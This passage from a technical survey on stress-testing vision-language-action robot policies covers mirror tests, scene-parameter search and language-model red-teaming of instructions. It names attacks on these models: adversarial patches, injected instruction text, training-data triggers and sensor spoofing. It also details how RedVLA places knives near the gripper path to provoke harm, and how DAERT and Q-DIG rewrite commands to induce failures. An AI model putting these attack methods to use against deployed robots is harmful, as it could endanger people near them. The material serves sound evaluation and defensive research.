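Natural variation comes from daylight, wear, clutter and other people's habits, whereas an attacker chooses a change because it causes a failure. Zhang and colleagues list attacks from earlier work, including image noise that people cannot see, altered patches, text added to the instruction and triggers hidden in the training data. An intruder could also spoof a sensor by feeding it a false signal.

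Tests with natural variation show which ordinary scenes cause failures and, if the tester knows the nominal distribution $p$, how often failures occur. Attacks have no nominal distribution, because an intruder picks whatever works and switches methods once engineers block it. Tests with attacks can instead show how much access and effort an intruder needs. A pixel pattern computed to defeat one network would almost never arise by chance, so a failure under it doesn't show how the robot will perform in ordinary use, and a policy that resists such patterns may still drop a cup in low sunlight.

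Sometimes an accident and an attack give the robot the same camera images. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests policies with degraded, outdated or inconsistent images, in about 196,000 simulated rollouts and 200 real ones. An outdated image may come from a slow network or from an intruder who replays old video. The robot responds the same way in both cases, but maintenance records can be used to estimate only how often the network fails, not how often an intruder attacks.

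*RedVLA* lies between the two. Its objects are ordinary, but the search puts each one where the arm is likely to hit or grasp it. Within ten adjustments, the search made π0.5 carry out the chosen unsafe behavior in 95.5% of rollouts. This rate does not estimate how often π0.5 would cause harm in a kitchen that had not been arranged to make it fail.

### Catalogues of variation

In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025), Gao, Belkhale and colleagues classify changes by their effect on a policy's inputs and on the correct output. A change is visual if it alters the first camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. For "put carrot on plate", a new table surface is a visual change, rewording the instruction as "put the orange object on the plate" is semantic, and a heavier carrot that looks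 the same is behavioural. Moving the carrot is both visual and behavioural. The three types and their combinations give seven categories, which contain 22 axes in all. The scheme doesn't cover infeasible scenes, because its definition relies on an expert who succeeds.

Gao and colleagues ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering 14 axes of variation. In one set of tests, models that did well on one visual axis tended to do well on the other visual axes, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation between axes in different categories was 0.02. These figures come from only a few models, but they suggest that testing with changed table colours cannot replace testing with changed wording.

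LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0 failed every test with changed positions, and π0.5 succeeded in 8 to 38% of them, depending on the suite. OpenVLA still scores 52% overall, despite solving none of the position or task tests, because a memorised movement works when only the wording or an object's colour changes. RageVLA, which learned from rearranged scenes, scores 72% overall, and a larger version scores 73%, compared with 53% for π0.5. On the position and task tests alone, the two versions average 55% and 56%, and π0.5 averages 11%. Singh and Kanjilal mention ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs a program for each task. It comes close to full success on such changes, but it was tested with its own layouts and extra sensor data.

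LIBERO-Plus divides its seven kinds of change into 21 components. As with π0, the changes that lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success most were a moved camera, which cut it from 97.1% to 59.7%, and a different starting pose, which cut it to 37.2%. Pairs of changes lowered its success more than their separate effects would predict. Among newer policies, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, and *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) reports 85.0%, but only 66.0% on the suite of long tasks. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% for a policy that reaches 99.0% on standard LIBERO. Fei and colleagues kept tasks that none of four models could solve, without separating impossible tasks from hard ones, but ΔWAM's result means that at most about 12% of the benchmark's tasks can be impossible.

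LIBERO-Pro2.0 includes 22 kinds of change made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the object's destination was moved beforehand, but in only 29.2% when the destination was moved during the rollout.

| Test | High-scoring policy | Unchanged scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO | RageVLA, larger version | 96% | 73% |
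| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes before the start | MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes during the rollout | LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 81.8% |

### The missing mirror

Many homes have mirrors, but none of these catalogues has an axis for them. A search cannot find failures along a parameter it was not given. Gao and colleagues say that they derived their axes from experience and that others may need to add more.

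*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds mirrors to eight tasks from the benchmark RoboDojo. The resulting scenes, called RoboDojo-Mirror, have one upright mirror, two upright mirrors or a mirrored tabletop. Without mirrors, five policies succeeded in 61 to 73% of rollouts. Averaged over the three mirror conditions, their success rates fell by 11 to 57 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra, a general model that controls the robot through software tools, had the smallest drop. Its success rate went from 65.0% to 62.5% with one mirror and to 47.5% with the mirrored tabletop, so these scenes are clearly not impossible.

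An upright mirror also gets in the arm's way. To separate the effect of reflections from that of obstruction, Liu and colleagues tested two of the policies with non-reflective panels of the same shape. Between 50 and 88% of the failures that occurred only with the mirror involved no contact with the mirror or panel, so collisions cannot explain them all. But obstruction alone appears to have caused much of the drop in success. In 120 pairs of rollouts comparing a single mirror with a single panel, the policy WALL-OSS failed only with the mirror 9 times and only with the panel 4 times. It succeeded in about 26% of rollouts with the panel, compared with 21.7% with the mirror and 67.5% with neither. Reflections mattered more with two mirrors, which lowered success rates below those with panels by 19 points for WALL-OSS and 32.5 points for the other policy, Awomo-0.5.

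The mirrored tabletop is better evidence about reflections because it adds no obstacle. On it, the success rate of a policy called Rex-M1 Preview fell from 66.7% to 4.2%. Another policy, VPP2, fell from 97.8% to 4.4% on three grasping tasks. In 95.6% of its rollouts on the mirrored tabletop, VPP2 closed the gripper away from the object and lifted the empty gripper, which it never did on the normal table. Liu and colleagues did not test an unfamiliar tabletop without reflections, so part of the drop could come from the new surface. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of 40 trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop.

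## Searching scene parameters for failures

A catalogue of changes lists what a tester can vary, and a search program chooses the values. In each round, the program proposes one or more scenes, each a vector $x$ of scenario parameters, and the simulator runs the policy in them. The failure oracle gives each rollout a score $c(x)$, for instance the robustness score, which falls as the robot comes closer to failing and is negative once it has failed. The program then uses the scores to propose the next scenes, and search methods differ mainly in how they do this.

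### Random sampling

The simplest method draws every scene at random, without using the scores. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) tested seven early VLAs this way. Its generator has ten parameters: the type, position and orientation of the target objects and of any distracting objects, the number of distracting objects, the brightness of the light, and the camera's position and angle. It produced 18,604 scenes for four tasks, and the experiments took 78,604 rollouts and more than 580 GPU hours.

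On average, the policies picked up the right object in 12.8% of scenes, and the best policy did so in 34.4%. The policies put one object into another in only 0.5% of scenes. Wang and colleagues then repeated the 1,434 successful rollouts with different lighting or a slightly moved camera. With brighter or dimmer light, 61.3% still succeeded, and with the moved camera, 34.0% did. Some of the original successes might have failed a second time even with nothing changed, so these figures probably slightly overstate the effect of the light and the camera.

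Random sampling was good enough for these policies because nearly every scene produced a failure. It is much less useful for a policy that fails in one scene out of a thousand, because a tester would need about 3,000 random rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Rollouts in VLATest took about 20 seconds each, so 3,000 of them would take more than 16 hours on one simulator.

### The cross-entropy method and CMA-ES

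The cross-entropy method draws scenes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and keeps moving that distribution towards the scenes with the lowest scores. One update is easy to do by hand. Suppose the tester varies only the position of a mug, in centimetres to the right of the counter's centre and towards its back. The search starts at the centre, $m = (0, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in both directions, and draws six scenes:

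| Mug position (right, back) | Score |
|---|---|
| (12, 12) | 0.1 |
| (12, 6) | 0.2 |
| (6, 6) | 0.3 |
| (−10, 4) | 0.6 |
| (2, −12) | 0.7 |
| (−8, −9) | 0.9 |

The robot has not failed yet, but it came closest to failing when the mug was at the back right. The method keeps the three lowest-scoring scenes and fits a new Gaussian to them. The new mean is (10, 8), the average of the three positions. The variance is 8 in each direction, so the standard deviation shrinks from 10 cm to 2.8 cm, and the next six scenes will lie close to (10, 8). If the failures are at (30, 25), the search may stall before reaching them, so testers often blend the new Gaussian with the old one.

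CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, handles this better. Corso and colleagues mention it as a method that falsification software has used without modification. It also moves the mean to (10, 8) if the three scenes have equal weight, but it measures their spread from the old mean, so the spread includes the distance that the search has just moved. With a learning rate of 0.5, larger than usual to keep the numbers simple, the new covariance matrix is

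$$C' = 0.5\begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 100\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}108 & 84\\ 84 & 72\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}104 & 42\\ 42 & 86\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix is the old covariance, and the second is the average of $(x_i - m)(x_i - m)^\top$ over the three scenes. The new distribution is an ellipse with a standard deviation of about 11.7 cm along the diagonal towards the back right and 7.2 cm across it, so the next scenes will spread out more in the direction that has lowered the score. The full algorithm also gives better scenes more weight and adjusts the overall step size, taking longer steps when recent moves point the same way and shorter ones when they cancel out.

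Both methods need a graded score, because six results marked only "pass" can't be ranked to choose the best three. They also need numeric parameters, because a Gaussian can describe the mug's position but not a choice between object types, such as a mug or a sponge.

### Bayesian optimisation and other predictors

Bayesian optimisation is designed for rollouts that take a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For any untried scene, the model gives a predicted score $\hat c(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$, which is small near scenes already run and large far from them. A common rule is to run the scene with the lowest value of $\hat c(x) - \kappa\, s(x)$, where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the search favours scenes with uncertain scores. With $\kappa = 1$, a scene with a predicted score of 0.2 and a standard deviation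 of 0.05 gets 0.15, while one with 0.4 and 0.3 gets 0.10. The program runs the second scene, although its predicted score is higher, because the robot could do much worse in it. The method can handle policies that behave randomly, but it becomes slow after thousands of rollouts and tends to work poorly with many parameters.

The Gaussian process here is a surrogate model, a cheap learned predictor of how a rollout will go. A surrogate can also be a simple classifier. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, combine one with adaptive random testing, which generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from every scene tried before. One version of FATE-VLA sorts the candidates by that distance and runs the first one that the classifier expects to fail. Another gives each candidate the score

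$$\alpha\, p_{\text{fail}} + (1 - \alpha)\, d, \qquad \alpha = \min(0.85,\ i/N),$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted probability of failure, $d$ is the distance to the nearest earlier scene, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $i$ is the number of the current test out of $N$. Suppose one candidate has $p_{\text{fail}} = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$, and another has 0.5 and 0.8. At test 20 of 200, they score 0.18 and 0.77, so the search explores. At test 180, they score 0.78 and 0.55, so it goes for the likely failure. After every rollout, the program retrains the classifier.

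Kanwal and colleagues tested four VLAs on picking up one of seven objects, with 200 rollouts per search and ten repetitions. GR00T-N1.6 failed in 35.6% of random scenes and in 65.3% of the scenes chosen by the best version of FATE-VLA. Adaptive random testing without the classifier that predicts failures reached only 36.5%, so almost all of the gain came from the classifier. The failures were not much more varied, covering 83.0% of the positions on the table with the best version and 78.2% with random sampling. Most of the extra failures therefore occurred in parts of the table where random sampling had already found some.

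*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate that predicts the course of a rollout as well as its outcome. The surrogate is a world model, a network that predicts step by step what the agent will do and what will happen next. It is trained on the log of the agent's own training. For each starting configuration, it generates several rollouts and averages its failure predictions, weighting each step by the probability that the rollout ends there. An ensemble of ten such models ranks 3,000 candidate configurations in about 30 seconds, and the simulator then runs only the top 50.

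Xu and colleagues tested agents trained by reinforcement learning: a car that parks, a car that drives round a track, and a simulated humanoid that must stay upright for 300 steps. For the humanoid, an average of 21.5 of the 50 scenes were new failures, compared with 17.6 for the best competing surrogate, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$). Imagining the rollout also hardly improved predictions for the humanoid. Xu and colleagues suggest that its starting pose largely determines whether it falls, so a classifier given the pose needs little other information.

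These two works can be compared on equal numbers of simulator rollouts. The failure counts for the VLAs are their failure rates multiplied by 200.

| System tested | Rollouts per search | Failures, random sampling | Failures, best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 200 | 191 | 195 |
| π0 | 200 | 108 | 147 |
| EO-1 | 200 | 73 | 120 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 200 | 71 | 131 |
| Humanoid | 50 | at most 4 | 21.5 |
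| Driving agent | 50 | under 1 | 12.2 |
| Parking agent | 50 | 0.5 | 14.5 |

Search helps most where failures are rare. It adds almost nothing for OpenVLA, which fails nearly everywhere, but finds 29 times as many failures as random sampling for the parking agent. Part of that advantage comes from extra data, since the surrogate for parking was trained on a log of about 5,000 earlier episodes. Trial-and-error training produces such a log anyway, but for a VLA trained only on human demonstrations, a tester would have to run those episodes separately. Neither work compares CMA-ES or Bayesian optimisation with these methods on the same policy.

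### Reinforcement learning as the searcher

A second neural network can also learn to search for failures. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) first runs the manipulation policy in a limited set of varied scenes and labels each rollout a success or a failure. It then trains a network to turn each scene's image and description into 512 numbers, placing scenes with the same outcome close together and scenes with different outcomes far apart. A reinforcement learning agent moves through the space of these numbers. At each step, the program finds the nearest labelled scene, rewards the agent if that scene was a failure, and subtracts a penalty if the agent has landed on the same scene several times in a row.

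This search needs no rollouts, even in simulation, so it takes very little compute, but the failures it finds are only predictions until someone runs them. Sagar and colleagues tested how well the agent ranks scenes by giving it 500 pairs of one success and one failure. It ranked the failure as riskier in 80.7% of cases, averaged over three tasks. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4o with five worked examples reached 54.3%. On 21 variations that the agent had not seen in training, its accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task. The predictions are useful, but these accuracy figures don't show how many failures a tester would find per rollout. The main comparison also doesn't include a simple lookup of the nearest labelled scene, which would use the same information.

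Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when the tester can intervene during the rollout, for example by pushing a walking robot. Each push can then depend on how the robot reacted to the last one.

### Collecting different failures

A search that only minimises the score can stay near the first failure it finds, because its objective doesn't reward finding different ones. If the arm hits a kettle when the mug is at the back right, the lowest scores are all near that spot, and the search may return 150 collisions with the kettle in which the mug's position differs by only a few millimetres.

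Xu and colleagues observed an extreme case with the driving agent. Starting from failures in the training log, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the worst scenes so far. On average, 36.8 of its 50 proposed scenes failed, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures already in the log. Nearly all the rest showed one kind of behaviour. When the same surrogate ranked fresh random scenes, the search found 12.2 new failures of 4.8 kinds. Xu and colleagues suspect that the surrogate's accuracy made the genetic algorithm's results worse, because it kept the search in a region where nearly every small change led to the same crash.

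Quality-diversity search avoids this by changing the objective. The tester chooses a few measures, numbers that describe how a rollout went, and divides the range of each into intervals. Two measures with ten intervals each give an archive of 100 cells. Each cell holds only the worst rollout of its kind so far, and the search tries to maximise the total over all cells:

$$\max \sum_{j=1}^{M} f(x_j),$$

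where $M$ is the number of cells, $x_j$ is the scene stored in cell $j$ and $f$ is the severity of the outcome, from 0 to 1. Empty cells count as 0. In MAP-Elites, the best-known version, the program picks a stored scene, changes it slightly, runs the policy and works out which cell the rollout belongs to. It stores the new scene if the cell is empty or holds a milder outcome. Near misses stay in the archive too and can lead to failures later.

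Suppose one search finds 150 failures of severity 1, all in two cells, for a total of 2. Another finds only 60 failures, but they fill 25 cells with an average severity of 0.6 per cell, for a total of 15. The second search did far better by this objective.

The result depends heavily on the measures. If they are the mug's two coordinates, the archive may fill up with the same gripper slip at 100 different mug positions. Measures of the robot's behaviour, such as the gripper's height and speed at the moment of failure, are more likely to separate different mistakes. But the tester can't use many measures, because five with ten intervals each give 100,000 cells, and visiting each cell once would take over three weeks at 20 seconds per rollout.

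Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) use an archive without cells in *The Pursuit of Diversity*. Their program, INDAGO-Nexus, selects scenes that strike a good balance between how likely a surrogate predicts failure to be and how much the scene differs from those in the archive. Bartlett and colleagues report up to 83% more distinct failures for a driving agent, and 40% more for a parking agent, than an earlier program that maximised predicted failure alone. In Xu and colleagues' tests on parking, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.7 new failures in 50 rollouts, while a genetic algorithm without the diversity aim found 5.4 with the same type of surrogate. Any benefit from the diversity aim in those tests was therefore mainly in the variety of failures, not their number.

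### Finding where failures begin

Testers sometimes need to know where the safe region ends. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) maps this boundary for a scripted pick-and-place controller, using eight parameters such as mass, friction and the number of obstacles. In an initial 10,000 scenes, spread evenly over the parameter ranges, a Franka arm succeeded 33.3% of the time. Kim then drew another 10,000 scenes from the ranges in which between 30% and 70% of rollouts succeeded. This second stage found fewer failures (3,615 instead of 6,668), which is acceptable here because a scene that always fails gives little information about where failures begin.

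From all 20,000 rollouts, Kim derived a formula for the friction $\mu^*$ at which an object of mass $m$ kilograms has an even chance of success:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}.$$

The formula gives a required friction of 0.43 for a 100 g object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although Kim's text states 0.62 for the latter. Above about 1.4 kg, the required friction exceeds 1.2, the highest value tested, so the formula predicts that the arm will fail more often than not at every friction value tested. A factory could use this to set a rule for which parts the robot may handle.

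Kim also ran seven VLAs, but only on a fixed list of 68 scenes, and every VLA failed in every scene. One was a version of GR00T N1.6 that had scored 97.65% on a LIBERO suite. Kim attributes the gap to differences between the two simulators and rules out a fault in the test program because the scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenes. However, a scripted controller doesn't depend on camera images as a VLA does, so its success doesn't show that the VLAs received suitable images. Since the VLAs failed even in the 20 ordinary scenes, Kim couldn't map a boundary between success and failure for them.

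### Searching for harm

Zhang and colleagues search for physical harm instead of failed tasks. Their system, RedVLA, records where the gripper travels, grasps and shakes in the unchanged scene, then places a hazardous object, such as a knife, in one of those areas. If the policy does no harm, RedVLA finds the point on the gripper's path that came closest to the object and moves the object a centimetre towards it. For harms that involve grasping the wrong thing, it uses the nearest point at which the gripper closed. It repeats this up to ten times. RedVLA needs very few rollouts because it starts from the robot's usual movements and uses each rollout to decide which way to move the object, whereas CMA-ES has to infer a direction from many scores.

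Among the six policies tested, π0.5 had the highest share of harmful rollouts, at 95.5%, and OpenVLA had the lowest, at 64.9%. Harms that take a single event, such as a collision, were the easiest to cause, at over 95% on average. Harms that require one event to follow another reached 66.1%.

Policies that were better at ordinary tasks did more harm in the hazardous scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, but it behaved unsafely in 90.5% of the hazardous scenes. A likely reason is that a competent policy reliably moves the arm where the search predicts it will go. π0.5 also completed its task in over 60% of the hazardous scenes, so it must have both completed the task and caused harm in more than half of them.

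### What a count of failures means

Kanwal and colleagues write that GR00T-N1.6's success rate "dropped" from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the policy stayed the same and only the choice of scenes changed. A better search would have lowered the rate further. Such a rate can be used to compare how well two searches find the same policy's failures, but like RedVLA's rates, it doesn't estimate how often the policy fails in ordinary use.

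Searching for failures is also a poor way to compare policies. If each policy gets its own search, a higher failure count may only mean that its failures were easier to find. Testing both policies on scenes found by searching against one of them puts that policy at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues found that scenes tuned against one policy generally worked best against that same policy.

The parameter ranges affect how many failures are found, even when the search is random. Kim tested a small arm, the UR3e, in 10,000 scenes, and it failed in over 90% of them, while the larger UR5e failed in about 26%. The test area was centred about half a metre from the base, which is as far as the UR3e can reach, so many of its failures were probably in scenes that no controller could have completed with that arm.

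Some failures are also due to chance. If a policy fails 5% of the time in every scene, 200 rollouts will produce about ten failures, and the ten scenes will have nothing in common. Xu and colleagues re-ran 10,658 of the humanoid's starting poses from the training log. About 750 had originally ended in a fall, and 439 of those succeeded the second time. The agent had kept learning in the meantime, which explains some of the change, but 406 other poses went from success to failure. A tester should therefore run each reported scene several more times and record how often it fails.

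### When two failures are the same

The strictest rule treats two failures as the same only if their parameters match. Xu and colleagues round parameters to four decimal places and use this rule to remove copies of known failures. But a failure still counts as new under this rule if the only change is that a mug has moved by a millimetre.

Grouping failures by what the robot did is more informative. Xu and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues both record each failed rollout as a series of measurements and sort the series into groups with a clustering algorithm. The number of groups found depends on how many the algorithm is allowed to form. Bartlett and colleagues choose that number with a statistical criterion, while Xu and colleagues repeat the comparison for every number from 2 to 40, which makes it harder to pick one that makes the results look good. The groups depend just as much on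 what is measured. For the humanoid, both teams use only the height of the body, so forward and backward falls can look identical.

If the parameters are numbers, a tester can also run scenes on the line between two failures. If the policy fails with the mug at two positions but succeeds with it halfway between them, the failures belong to separate regions along that line. If the policy fails all along the line, the two failures probably have the same cause, although the regions of two different causes can overlap.

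For an engineer, the most useful definition is that two failures are the same if one repair removes both. A camera mounted at the wrong angle might cause missed grasps, collisions and dropped mugs, which a clustering algorithm would put into three groups. This definition also takes the most work to apply, because the engineer has to make the repair and rerun all the failed scenes.

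## Tests written by language and image models

A search over scene parameters can vary only what a person has listed, and the catalogues of variation left out mirrors. Wording is even harder to list. CMA-ES can move a mug two centimetres to the left because position is numerical, but the wording of an instruction such as "put the mug on the rack" has no comparable scale.

Language and image models can propose changes that no engineer would have listed as parameters. A tester can ask one for thirty ways to tell a robot to open a drawer, or for a kitchen after a children's party. Such models now write instructions, build whole scenes with tasks in them, and edit the images from a robot's cameras.

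### Rewording the instruction

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, had GPT-4o write instructions in a loop:

1. GPT-4o gets a picture of the scene and a bare task name such as "turn_off_light", and writes a batch of instructions that should be hard for the robot to understand. It writes five batches, and the program keeps the one with the most varied wordings.
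2. The robot tries each instruction in simulation, and the benchmark's own success condition decides whether it failed.
3. The instructions that led to failures go into the next prompt as examples, and GPT-4o writes more like them.

The picture lets GPT-4o refer to objects in the scene, so "pick up the stuff on the table" can mean a single can. The examples are necessary because a language model can't predict which wordings a particular robot will fail on. No program checks afterwards whether the instructions are feasible, so only the prompt keeps them that way.

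The policy in these tests, 3D-Diffuser, is old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Its success rate fell from 90% to 53% on the benchmark CALVIN and from 79% to 3% on RLBench. On RLBench the first batch was enough, so the loop never had to run. When GPT-4o simply rephrased the original instructions, without a picture or feedback, the CALVIN figure fell to 66.9%, so rephrasing alone accounted for more than half of the drop on that benchmark. Karnik and colleagues suspect that the RLBench result was so bad because templates produced RLBench's training instructions, whereas people wrote CALVIN's. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues audited several other widely used training sets and also found little variety in their instructions.

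The loop rewards only failure, apart from its choice of the most varied batch, so it can keep producing the same kind of sentence. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, apply quality-diversity search to the problem. Their program, Q-DIG, has an archive with eight cells, one for each style of instruction. The styles include slang, rare words, needless adverbs and step-by-step directions. In each round, GPT-4o takes a stored instruction and rewrites it in another style, with the picture of the scene in view. The robot tries the new version several times, and GPT-4o then judges which style it really has. Each cell keeps the instruction $c$ with the highest value of

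$$J(c) = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts that succeed with that instruction. $J$ is 0.25 when the robot succeeds half the time, about 0.05 when it succeeds once in twenty attempts, and 0 when it always fails. Gibberish therefore scores nothing, which is a neat way to keep it out. Unfortunately, a perfectly ordinary sentence on which the robot always fails also scores nothing, and an owner would want to know about that sentence most of all.

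Srikanth and colleagues also retrained three policies on the wordings they found. They divided the 50 existing demonstrations for each task among the original instruction and eight of Q-DIG's wordings, and recorded no new ones. The table gives success rates before and after this retraining on LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks that all start from the same scene. "ERT" stands for wordings from the loop of Karnik and colleagues.

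| Policy | Original wording | New Q-DIG wordings | New ERT wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.4% → 93.8% | 63.9% → 88.9% | 66.2% → 66.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% → 96.4% | 67.5% → 73.4% | 62.3% → 70.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.0% → 64.8% | 33.7% → 55.1% | 18.1% → 37.6% |

After training on Q-DIG's wordings, OpenVLA-OFT got much better at instructions in Q-DIG's style but hardly better at those in ERT's. Training on ERT's wordings instead gave it a higher average over all the test instructions (87.3% against 82.1%). GR00T N1.6 improved on strange wordings but lost 12 points on the ordinary one, which seems a net loss for a robot whose owner mostly gives ordinary instructions. The source of the wordings can also matter a lot. Training OpenVLA-OFT on GPT-4o's plain rephrasings cut its success on the original instructions to 62.2%, while the same method left π0.5 at 96.8%. A real arm told to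 push a Coke can failed all ten attempts with one Q-DIG wording before the extra training and succeeded in seven of ten after it.

*Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacking language model itself by reinforcement learning. An attacker that learns only to maximise failures tends to repeat a few tricks, and the paper's method, DAERT, is meant to prevent this. According to Failure First's summary of the same title, DAERT scores a half-written instruction by the average result over the ways of finishing it, whereas an ordinary learner would score it by the best one. Suppose one in ten endings makes the robot fail for one opening, and six in ten do for another. The best ending is equally good for both, but the averages are 0.1 and 0.6, so DAERT favours the second opening, which leads to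 many different failures.

π0's average success rate fell from 93.33% to 5.85% under DAERT's instructions, and Failure First gives a fall from 76.5% to 6.25% for OpenVLA. These drops are far larger than Q-DIG's, but the two methods have different aims. Q-DIG looks for wordings that fail about half the time, and DAERT for wordings that fail always.

These methods can't find failures if the policy ignores its instructions. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) cites earlier tests in which neither paraphrases nor nonsense lowered a policy's accuracy, so it makes sense to check for this first with nonsense instructions. According to Failure First, Tong and colleagues left out π0.5 because it succeeded even when the instruction asked for no action. Q-DIG's results on LIBERO-Goal suggest that whether a policy ignores its instructions depends on the tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, the starting scene doesn't reveal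 which of the ten tasks to do, and changing the wording clearly worsened π0.5's performance.

### Whether a strange wording is a fair instruction

The security company Promptfoo's *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility* lists some of DAERT's rewordings. The attacker reworded "Put the milk in the basket" as an instruction to retrieve the carton, orient it correctly for insertion and deposit it gently without disturbing anything else on the floor. Given this version, the robot knocked the carton over.

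This task is harder than the original, but the failure is still real. A robot that followed the long instruction would have put the milk in the basket, which is all the success condition checks. However, the condition is too lenient for the longer task, because a robot that put the milk in the basket and scattered everything else on the floor would still pass.

Other rewordings don't meet this standard. Karnik and colleagues' loop changed CALVIN's instruction "slide the pink block to the left" to "Move the pink block to the left side of the table." If the block is already on the left side, a robot can follow the new instruction by doing nothing, which fails the old success condition. If the block is at the far right, the new instruction requires a much longer push.

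DAERT uses filters to guard against such changes of meaning. Failure First reports that another language model must score an instruction's similarity to the original at 0.6 or higher, and that the instruction may have at most 50 words. This similarity score is a weak safeguard for robots. "Put the bowl left of the plate" and "put the bowl right of the plate" differ by one word and could easily pass as similar, but they send the arm to opposite sides.

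A fair instruction may still be one that nobody would say. Srikanth and colleagues asked 40 people to rank three rewordings of each task, one from each method, by how human they sounded. Q-DIG's rewordings ranked best, averaging 1.67, compared with 2.10 for plain rephrasing and 2.24 for ERT. On a seven-point scale, however, Q-DIG's lead over plain rephrasing was small enough to be due to chance. A ranking also can't show whether people would say any of the three, and one of Q-DIG's examples is "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

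Owners may be more likely to say too little than too much. Yang and colleagues wrote vague, normal and specific instructions for the RoboLab tasks, and π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% with the normal ones to 15.3% with the vague ones. They found this weakness without a search. DAERT's listed examples all make instructions longer and more detailed, so a tester who relied on DAERT could miss failures caused by vague instructions.

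### From a prompt to a simulated scene

Testing a sentence is easy, but simulating a room requires the exact shape, weight and position of everything in it. SceneSmith, the generator by Pfaff and colleagues, builds a room in stages from a written description. It lays out the walls, then adds furniture, then things on the walls and ceiling, and finally the small objects on each shelf and table. At every stage, a designer agent places objects, a critic agent scores the result, and an orchestrator accepts it, asks for changes or returns to an earlier version.

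When the designer requests an object, an image model draws it, another program turns the drawing into a three-dimensional shape, and a vision-language model estimates its mass and friction. Cupboards and other objects with moving parts come from a fixed library, because generators don't yet reliably make working hinges. The rooms contain 71 objects on average, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier systems.

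The agents often leave objects overlapping or badly balanced, so a program pushes overlapping objects apart and lets the room settle under gravity. After this, 1.2% of objects still collided and 95.6% stayed where they were, but in whole houses only 79.8% stayed where they were.

RoboLab's generator gives the language model much less freedom. The model gets a theme such as "messy counter" and a catalogue of about 300 objects. It can specify only that an object goes in, on or around another one, or anywhere on the table, and the solver works out the coordinates. A language model can also write the tasks, including the instruction and the program that checks success. Other programs then check that the code is valid and that the objects exist. People made all 120 tasks on which π0.5 scored 28.0%, so that score doesn't measure how hard the generated tasks are.

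A simulated scene can be physically stable but unsuitable for its task. In *A Task-Driven Simulation Generation Platform for Embodied Learning and Evaluation*, Zhao and Yang (2026) gave 50 requests to six generators that all used the same language model. EmbodiedGen V2 scored 73 out of 100 for physical stability but only 4 for task readiness, which covers whether the robot can reach the objects, whether it has room to work, and whether doors open. SceneSmith scored 69 for task readiness, and Zhao and Yang's own system, EmbodiedStudio, scored 98.

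In EmbodiedStudio, a coding agent writes the scene, the task, the robot's behaviour and the scoring program together, runs them in a simulator and fixes errors. A separate reviewer, which can't edit anything, looks for mistakes. In one kitchen, it found that a cabinet's trim blocked the place where a jar had to go. When Zhao and Yang removed either of these checks, the readiness score stayed at 97 or 98, but stability fell from 80 to about 60. The high readiness score may instead come from writing the scene and the task together, or from a better stock of ready-made objects, since each generator used its own.

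*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) turns video of a real tabletop into a digital twin, a copy of the scene in simulation. A series of models estimates depth, separates out the objects one at a time and builds a shape for each, which takes about five minutes per object. The system then makes "digital cousins" of the scene, in which the objects serve the same purpose but their shapes, their arrangement or the task changes. For example, a mug may get a different handle, or an object may move from beside a basket into it.

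Ranawaka and colleagues use the cousins mainly as training data, though the comparisons also reveal failures. A policy trained only on the twin never stored a marker successfully in the rearranged scenes, while one trained on such scenes succeeded 16% of the time. SimFoundry can also be used to test policies, and its scores correlate closely with results on real robots.

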